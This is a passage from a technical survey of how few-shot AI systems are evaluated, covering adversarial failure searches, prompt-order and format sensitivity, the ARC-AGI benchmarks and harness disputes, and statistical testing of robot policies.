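- **Nine rounds of alternating training**, in which the attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games, though fewer when KataGo searched more deeply.
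- **A different type of neural network.** It lost to ring attacks too.

The repairs made KataGo harder to attack, but none taught it the general rule about ring-shaped groups, which amateurs learn easily. Good results against the old attacker were therefore poor evidence that a repair had worked.

### Changing the order of the demonstrations

With a few-shot learner, the evaluator can look for failures by varying the demonstrations as well as the test cases. The simplest way to vary the demonstrations is to reorder them.

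Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried them all on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When the task was to classify film reviews, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. A good order for one model could also be bad for another, as when the same order scored 88.7% with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down.

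The effect is much smaller in more recent models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when they reordered the demonstrations and 2.3 when they replaced them with different ones. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst of 24 orders would typically differ by about 8 points, which is still enough to change which of two similar models scores higher. The researchers didn't test the largest models, and GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open models.

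Adding demonstrations does not reliably remove sensitivity to their order. In experiments with 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that order mattered little on simple tasks with many demonstrations. On reasoning tasks with worked solutions, order mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew. Each measurement used only five random orders, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

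### Changing the format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed prompt details such as capital letters, colons and line breaks while keeping the words and their order the same. They compared ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest gap they found was 76. To search more formats cheaply, they tried each one on a few cases, then ran more tests on those that looked best. They searched for the worst format in the same way. With 320 formats and GPT-3.5, this cost less than $10 per task.

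In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the demonstrations. Across 30 characters, scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU varied by 18 to 29 points for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers could make any of the three rank first by choosing the character. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Telling the model which separator to expect improved scores, by 14.2 points for one Qwen model.

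Some apparent failures come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. When they scored the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on one science exam by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its scores ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let it answer freely and had another model judge the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human graders largely agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues did not vary the separators, so their result doesn't settle how much of GPT-4o's drop was real, but it shows that an evaluator should read the failed answers before blaming the model.

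Average scores can also stay steady while answers to individual questions change with the wording of the instructions. On a harder science exam, the graders found that Gemma 2 answered 24 of 50 questions correctly with some instructions and incorrectly with others. These gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, but someone searching for an instruction that causes failure would have found one for each of those 24 questions. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) also describes the effect of wording on overall scores as small but measurable in few-shot tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

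### Choosing misleading demonstrations

A more demanding test uses demonstrations that are all correct but suggest the wrong rule. For example, the billing complaints might be the only demonstrations that mention a sum of money. If the system fails on cases that break this pattern but passes the same cases when given more varied demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations caused the failure.

Recent models are still sensitive to this choice. The experiment by Tong and colleagues found a 40-point gap between ambiguous and identifying demonstrations. The evaluator can fairly count such errors against the system only if the instructions or common knowledge make the intended rule clear.

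Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested a related problem with demonstrations that follow a false rule. Their prompts present a pseudoscientific claim with several worked examples, and hint that it is, say, somebody's personal theory. The model then has to answer a question about the real world. The percentages of answers across 3,500 such prompts included:

| Model | Real-world answer | Answer from the false rule | Neither |
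|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6 | 40.4 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9 | 81.9 | 5.2 |

In a separate experiment on Qwen3 models, removing the demonstrations helped about four times as much as removing the statement of the theory. These scores measure a model's ability to recognise when a rule applies more than its ability to learn one. Following demonstrations that contradict prior knowledge counts as failure here, but it counted as success in the flipped-label tests by Wei and colleagues. The only difference is a hint in the prompt.

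### Automating the search

Software can now run the whole search. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start with questions from an existing benchmark and repeat four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes a new question with a definite answer, using web search or Python code to check that answer.
2. **Test.** The model under test replies, and a judge model compares the reply with the correct answer.
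3. **Keep.** The program stores the question and records whether the model failed.
4. **Vary.** The program picks a stored question and requests either a close variant of it or a question on a neglected topic.

To decide which question to build on, the program gives each candidate the score

E/N + β√(ln M / N).

N is the number of tests so far in the branch that grew from that question, and E is the number of failures among them. M is the number of tests in the larger branch that contains it, and β sets how much the program favours questions with few tests. With M = 100 and β = 0.5, a branch with 6 failures in 10 tests scores 0.94, while one with 1 failure in 2 tests scores 1.26. The program would therefore explore the second branch next, despite its lower failure rate.

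Huang and colleagues used a program to generate questions based on five benchmarks and tested 12 models on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% to 46% of the generated questions, depending on the benchmark, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed 71% to 90%. An earlier automated method produced failure rates of 38% to 67% on the same model. Each test cost under ten cents on average. The program also grouped similar failures and compared them with nearby successes to describe where each weakness began and ended. It found ten groups of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2, while the benchmarks' own questions revealed four.

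These percentages describe how well the search works. They do not mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 40% of ordinary questions wrong, because the program keeps returning to topics where the model has already failed.

ProbeLLM tests general knowledge and skills, but an evaluator could use the same loop on a few-shot learner by also varying the demonstrations, their order and their format. Each new case needs a reliable answer. A program can supply it when the intended rule is a program, as in the puzzles with coloured grids. For customer complaints, a person may have to check the failures, since a mistake in the answer key looks like a mistake by the system.

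### Interpreting the result

A single confirmed failure refutes the claim that a system is always right, but it is weak evidence about whether the system is good enough to use. KataGo remained far better than any human in ordinary play, where opponents don't try to build traps around ring-shaped groups. People also fail on unusual cases. On a sample of HANS, 95 online workers averaged 76%, although three linguists averaged 97%. The workers made about as many mistakes when the right answer was "yes" as when it was "no", whereas the models nearly always answered "yes", so the workers probably weren't using the same shortcuts.

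Once the evaluator can describe the failing cases, estimating how many errors they cause is fairly easy. Suppose the complaints system fails on 90% of complaints with all ten features. The evaluator can count such complaints in the company's records without knowing the right department for any of them. If they make up 0.1% of the total, this weakness causes errors in 0.09% of all complaints. That estimate assumes nobody produces such complaints on purpose. After the Go attack became public, other people used it to beat several top programs, so the positions that exposed the weakness were no longer as rare as ordinary play had suggested.

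An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because it shows only that one searcher found nothing with the resources available. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weakness in that time. An unsuccessful search is more informative if the evaluator reports how many cases it tried, what it was allowed to change and what access it had to the system. It also helps to run the same search on a system with a known fault, because if the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

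### Comparing models on selected failures

Adversarial tests can be unfair to the models used to build them. Suppose models A, B and C each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and an evaluator keeps only the 200 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on this test. If B comes from the same pretrained model as A and shares 150 of its errors, B scores 25%. If C's errors are unrelated to A's, C scores about 80%.

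*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) documents this effect in real test sets. Removing the questions that were easy for one model lowered every model's score and changed the ranking in ways that depended on which model was used as the filter. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter could drop in the ranking. On two datasets, the strongest filters also left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the order. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes scoring models on questions chosen using their own answers as circular analysis.

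ProbeLLM's failure rates don't rank models fairly either, because each model received different questions. To compare models, an evaluator can find questions that systems outside the comparison get wrong, then give those questions to every model being compared. This ranking applies only to the kinds of question those outside systems got wrong, so the evaluator also needs a random sample of questions from ordinary use to find out which model makes the fewest errors there.

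## The ARC-AGI benchmarks, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet designed his grid puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now runs a yearly competition and tests commercial models itself. The series consists of the original puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), harder puzzles from 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) and small video games from 2026 (ARC-AGI-3).

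### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize presents the definition as covering a range of tasks and accounting for the system's prior knowledge, the amount of experience it has had and the difficulty of the generalisation.

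Two systems can therefore have the same score and differ greatly in intelligence. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 parameters and no earlier training that starts afresh on each puzzle. It also reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1, though on a different set of puzzles. By Chollet's definition, CompressARC's result is more impressive because it depended less on earlier preparation.

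ARC-AGI-1 and 2 don't calculate this efficiency. They count right answers and rely on safeguards to stop preparation from helping.

### Safeguards

The first safeguard is secrecy. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses only for final competition scores. It uses another 120 "semi-private" puzzles to test commercial models and to rank entries during the competition. These have passed through AI companies' servers, so they could have leaked.

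ARC Prize also tests the puzzles on people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two members of the public had solved it independently. This check limits ambiguity, since two strangers are unlikely to reach the same answer if the demonstrations don't suggest a rule that people find natural. But a typical person can't necessarily solve every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent experiment in which online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, though 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

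The third safeguard limits the knowledge a puzzle may require. The designers allow only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry, which children acquire before about age four. In ARC-AGI-3 they also exclude letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

### Scores on the grid puzzles

Most of the early results below come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The figures for GPT-4o and o3 come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. The latest result comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

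| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement harness | 54% |
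| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

These scores come from very different systems. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, and a version that used 172 times as much computing power reached 87.5%. The refinement harness, built by the company Poetiq, had Gemini improve its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and their developers build them specifically for ARC.

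The competition winner's rise from 24% to 91.25% is far too large to be luck. With 120 puzzles, the margin of error on the later score is about 5 points either way. Picking the best of thousands of entries also slightly inflates the winning score, but Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%.

Part of the rise comes from better starting models. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters, trained first on artificial puzzles and then on the demonstrations in each test puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another process inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and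 training, so the score can't be attributed to the language model alone. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard, so a good share of the puzzles evidently don't require a large general model.

### Training on look-alike puzzles

A private test set stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on millions of similar puzzles. The organisers describe a simple way to do it:

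1. Have a model invent new puzzles in the same format.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

After enough rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something the model has practised on, so it will have much less to work out from the demonstrations. The organisers believe something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, though they can't tell whether anyone intended it.

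Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. While solving one, Gemini described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. It must have learned this colour code in training. This is strong evidence that its training data contained ARC material, but weaker evidence that it trained on generated look-alikes, because the colour code also appears in public material about the original puzzles.

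Chollet and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure how much this familiarity raises scores. GPT-5.2 scored lower when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, but the drop is only a rough guide to the effect.

Whether such training makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used to show. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on enough linear functions that the models could learn new ones. Similarly, a model that has practised on a million look-alike puzzles may be competent at ARC puzzles, and a private set drawn from the same range tests that fairly. But Chollet wanted to know how a system copes with tasks its developers did not prepare it for, and after such training the score provides much less evidence about that.

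### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

The designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. The 25 public games are easier than the 55 semi-private and 55 private games, and they leave out many of the mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. According to ARC Prize (2026), the third-placed entrant in the mid-2026 round of the competition found that results on the public games did not reliably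 predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If *a* is the system's number of actions on a level and *h* is the human baseline, the level score is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score for the game is

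(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%.

Speed on early levels can't make up for missing later ones, because the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In this example, the limit is 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

A score of 60% can therefore describe a system that completes 60% of the work at human speed, or one that finishes every game but takes about 29% more actions than the baseline. An evaluator also needs the completion rate to interpret the score.

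### What the human baseline represents

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first try. When the organisers launched the benchmark, they used the second-best player's count, but one lucky run could distort a level's scores. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the change, which raised scores by about half a point.

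Each level's median excludes people who got stuck on it, so the baseline on hard levels reflects the more successful players. People completed a whole public game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%), by ARC Prize's count. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, BP35. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one. The average tester would score well below 100%, and OpenAI has estimated that score at 48% for the public games.

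When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize stops a run when a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level completed within that limit earns at least 4%. A score of 0.5% therefore means that the model completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

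### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness. In a run with the higher-scoring harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The organisers found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised them, because they had expected that even a model that finished the games would need many more actions than people in order to explore. Astra kept short notes in a code of its own, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

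Action counts measure how much experience a player needs with a game, which is close to what Chollet meant by efficiency. They don't include reasoning, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra learned the games from fewer actions than people needed, but at a much higher price.

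### The dispute over the harness

Astra has two scores because of a disagreement that began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

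OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, as its own products do. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes Chollet's reply. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. The headline's claim is also doubtful because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% presumably came from the harder hidden ones, since ARC Prize's official leaderboard doesn't report scores on public games.

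ARC Prize now reports two results. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra's scores on the semi-private games were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
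| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much the model reasons, but with the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects it. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every turn.

The disagreement resembles the one over counting in letter-string analogies. The table leaves little doubt that the model scores lower when it loses its earlier reasoning, but the two sides disagree on whether coping with that loss is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with only its own notes. OpenAI wants the test to reflect the conditions under which people use its models.

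The adapter score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with its memory features. The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but it partly measures how well each model writes notes to itself. The choice of harness still affected comparisons in December 2026. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, a gap of about 20 points. With adapters, they scored 100% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%.

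### Harnesses built for the games

Developers can raise scores much further by designing the harness around the benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one called Schema, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan moves. This suits the scoring method, because simulated moves don't count as actions. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has now had three very different scores on the same 25 public games:

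| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's score is somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. More importantly, anyone can study the public games before designing a harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several self-reported scores of 99% or 100% on these games. To show how little such scores can prove, the organisers published a program that gets 100% by replaying moves recorded from people and would be useless on any other game.

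ARC Prize also commissioned a test of whether hand-built harnesses carry over to new games. Researchers designed the harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the full public set, which they had not seen. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% both with and without that harness.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games a designer has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. These two results don't quite support that, because neither game was among the three that the researchers worked from, and the harness apparently helped with TR87 but failed on BP35. BP35 is also harder for people, since 2 of 14 completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The results show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play at least one of the games well, so its near-zero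 score without a harness understated what it could do. They also show that an average over several games can hide complete failure on one.

The competition accepts systems designed for ARC-AGI-3 and tests them on hidden games. The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. In Frieder's system, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, the model tests guesses about a game with a few moves at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files for later use. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, but one version had extra training on records of the system at work. Because the games were hidden, these scores are much better evidence of competence than 100% on the public set. But they measure a model together with software and training that people prepared for this kind of game, so they would not count as evidence of general intelligence under the organisers'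 own rules for the official leaderboard.

### New tasks in a fixed format

Leading systems took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, less than two on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. They can now learn hidden tasks from very little experience, at least when the tasks have a familiar format. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% means that it completed all 55 semi-private games, and those games are a random sample of the games that the same studio would produce, then an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would complete more than 94.7% of such games. The claim doesn't extend to games from other designers, who may have different habits.

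Success in one format has not reliably predicted success in the next. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the experiment by Beger and colleagues, but scored between 0.2% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The harness caused some of that drop, as the TR87 result shows. The rest suggests that skill with the puzzles did not transfer well to exploring a game and discovering its goal.

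The later rise on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain. Models may have become better at learning in general, or their developers may have trained them on similar games. The organisers call this second possibility "domain-specific overfitting". They can exclude specially built harnesses from the official leaderboard, but they can't inspect the training data of a commercial model they test through its public interface. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which makes such training less effective but doesn't rule it out.

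When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true outside a game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of Chollet's approach, that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The move from puzzles to games only partly answers this criticism, since both use small coloured grids.

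Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. The benchmark's first scores will be especially informative, because developers will have had little chance to train on similar tasks. ARC Prize should publish those scores for both harnesses, so that nobody mistakes a model's lack of memory for an inability to learn.

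## Robots taught from a few demonstrations

Researchers tend to judge a robot's *policy*, the program that turns camera images into movements, on a few dozen trials because physical trials are hard to repeat. After a robot folds a towel, someone has to crumple it again by hand, and it never lies quite as it did before, whereas a video game can be restarted repeatedly from exactly the same position.

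### Cost, drift and judgement

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) put the usual number of test trials below 50. Even those trials may not be comparable, because the lighting can change between the first and the last.

Evaluators also have to define success. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a book counts as shelved once it is at least halfway in. A robot passes the button task if it presses the right one of four buttons at least once before time runs out, so under a literal reading, a robot that pressed all four would also pass.

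Physical demonstrations can be ambiguous because the same actions can fit different goals (*ICLR*, 2026). If a person puts a cup down beside a plate, the goal could be a place next to the plate or a fixed spot on the table. Trials can distinguish the two only if testers move the plate, and each such change needs its own set of trials.

### A lower limit from 50 trials

Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They ran 50 trials in each of two new scenes, one with added objects that were not red and one with a red object among those added. The robot succeeded 38 times in the first scene and 4 times in the second. With 95% confidence, its success rate was at least 64.1% in the first scene and at least 3.5% in the second. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy for the first scene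 only.

One method removes the excess caution of the Clopper–Pearson limit by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, but two people who analyse the same 50 trials will then get slightly different limits.

The limit applies only to the scenes the evaluator sampled, and people are bad at guessing which changes matter. In simulation, a policy that handled cans did much worse with new colours for the can and the floor, but a policy that lifted cubes was hardly affected by a new cube colour. Vincent and colleagues also advise evaluators to record, before the first trial, how many trials they will run and how they will choose starting positions.

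### Comparing two policies and stopping early

When each trial takes effort, evaluators want to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better, but ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. Suppose an old and a new policy both succeed half the time, and an evaluator runs them in up to ten pairs. If the evaluator applies a 5% test after each pair and stops at the first significant lead for the new policy, the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better is about 8%, and it rises with more pairs.

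Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that treats the 5% as a budget. The evaluator fixes a maximum number of pairs and spreads the budget evenly over them. With a maximum of ten, each pair adds 0.5%. The evaluator may stop only at results that keep the total chance of a false alarm within the budget so far, whatever success rate two equally good policies might share. A simplified version works as follows, with the new policy's successes given first:

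- **After three pairs,** the best possible result is 3–0. Two equal policies produce it up to 1/64 of the time, or 1.6%. The budget so far is 1.5%, so the evaluator continues.
- **After four pairs,** 4–0 has a chance of at most 1/256, or 0.4%, and the budget is 2%. The evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better.
- **After five pairs,** 4–0 or 5–1 is enough. The chance of a false alarm by this point is at most 1.2%, and the budget is 2.5%.

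If no result justifies stopping by the tenth pair, the evaluator draws no conclusion. The full method uses more of the budget by sometimes stopping at borderline results, with a probability computed in advance.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to physical trials, including some with Octo and OpenVLA, two openly available policies trained on many tasks:

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials per side | STEP's decision |
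|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | After 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, new or familiar towel and mug | 28% and 80% | 50 | After 8 |
| Octo placing a carrot, more or fewer stray objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | None |
| Placing a carrot, Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | None |

The last two results don't show that the success rates were equal. If the observed rates were the true ones, the evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials per policy to confirm the difference. In the towel test, the 50 trials of each policy used five starting positions ten times each, so the result shows which policy was better at those positions but is much weaker evidence about other positions.

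### The Toyota study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), tests whether earlier training on many tasks helps a robot learn a new one. A large behaviour model (LBM) is a policy trained on many tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team fine-tuned its LBM on single tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on the same tasks.

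Each physical comparison followed the same steps:

1. The evaluator arranged a starting scene by matching the live camera view to a reference picture laid over it.
2. Every policy attempted that scene once, in random order, and the evaluator restored the scene after each attempt.
3. The evaluator, who didn't know which policy was running, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

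The random order kept gradual changes in lighting from favouring one policy. To check the scoring, other people re-examined about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those runs and with the original answer on 6.3% of the individual questions.

The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition, for a total of 1,800 physical runs, and added more than 47,000 in simulation. Five of the physical tasks were new to the pretrained model, including coring and slicing an apple and installing a bicycle rotor. The pretrained policies did better overall. The difference in full successes was statistically significant on only two of the five tasks, but the difference in the share of steps completed was significant on four, so an evaluator who counted only full successes would have missed part of the improvement.

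A pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table completed more of the task than a policy trained from scratch on all of them. Overall, pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five. Imitation methods typically need hundreds or thousands, so even a fivefold reduction still leaves dozens to collect. Pretraining could also do harm. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 runs.

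The study's results also depended on the scoring rule. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, where conditions should have been easier. This was probably because the simulator cut off slow runs, while human evaluators let the robot finish. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the physical runs, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

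Even in this careful design, the error margins don't account for differences between training runs, which were large among the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained. After the trials, the team also found a mistake in how its code scaled some of the training data. Repeating the physical runs would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment, where the mistake made little difference in ordinary conditions. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few trials for the size of the effects they report.

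### Laboratories that choose their own tasks

Five new tasks are still a small sample of what people might ask a robot to do. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) widened the sample by letting evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes, all using the same type of robot arm. A central server picked two policies at random, and the evaluator ran them one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which was better. The two runs in a comparison had to start from the same scene, but scenes could differ between comparisons.

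The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)).

If policy A's ability is 1 higher than policy B's, A should win about 73% of comparisons. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, since two policies will look alike on a task that is trivial or impossible for both. They also added terms for policies that suit some tasks better than others.

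To check RoboArena's ranking, the evaluators ran all seven policies on every task, which took 4,284 runs for 612 comparisons. RoboArena's ranking agreed with this reference better than a conventional fixed test with 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the tasks its evaluators had chosen, while the fixed test had to predict results on tasks it didn't contain. But a user's tasks won't be in the fixed test either, so the result is still a good argument for testing on varied tasks.

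When evaluators choose tasks freely, they change many things at once, so they can't easily tell whether a policy failed because of the camera angle or the position of an object. Users also can't learn from the ranking whether the best policy is good enough. Atreya and colleagues did not test what happens when an evaluator deliberately gives false preferences, and they expect that developers may eventually tune their policies to the ranking. The policies attempted the tasks without new demonstrations, so to compare few-shot learners, evaluators would have to record demonstrations of each chosen task and give both policies the same ones.

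### Predicting failures from edited images

Testing a policy under every kind of lighting or clutter would take far too long. In *predictive red teaming*, researchers instead estimate which changes will cause failures and save physical trials for those. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, did this for two policies that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations:

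1. An image generator edits photographs from ordinary trials, for example to add a person beside the table.
2. A second model compares four versions of each edit and picks the best, or rejects them all.
3. The policy's network converts each edited image into a list of numbers, and software measures how far this list lies from those for ordinary images.
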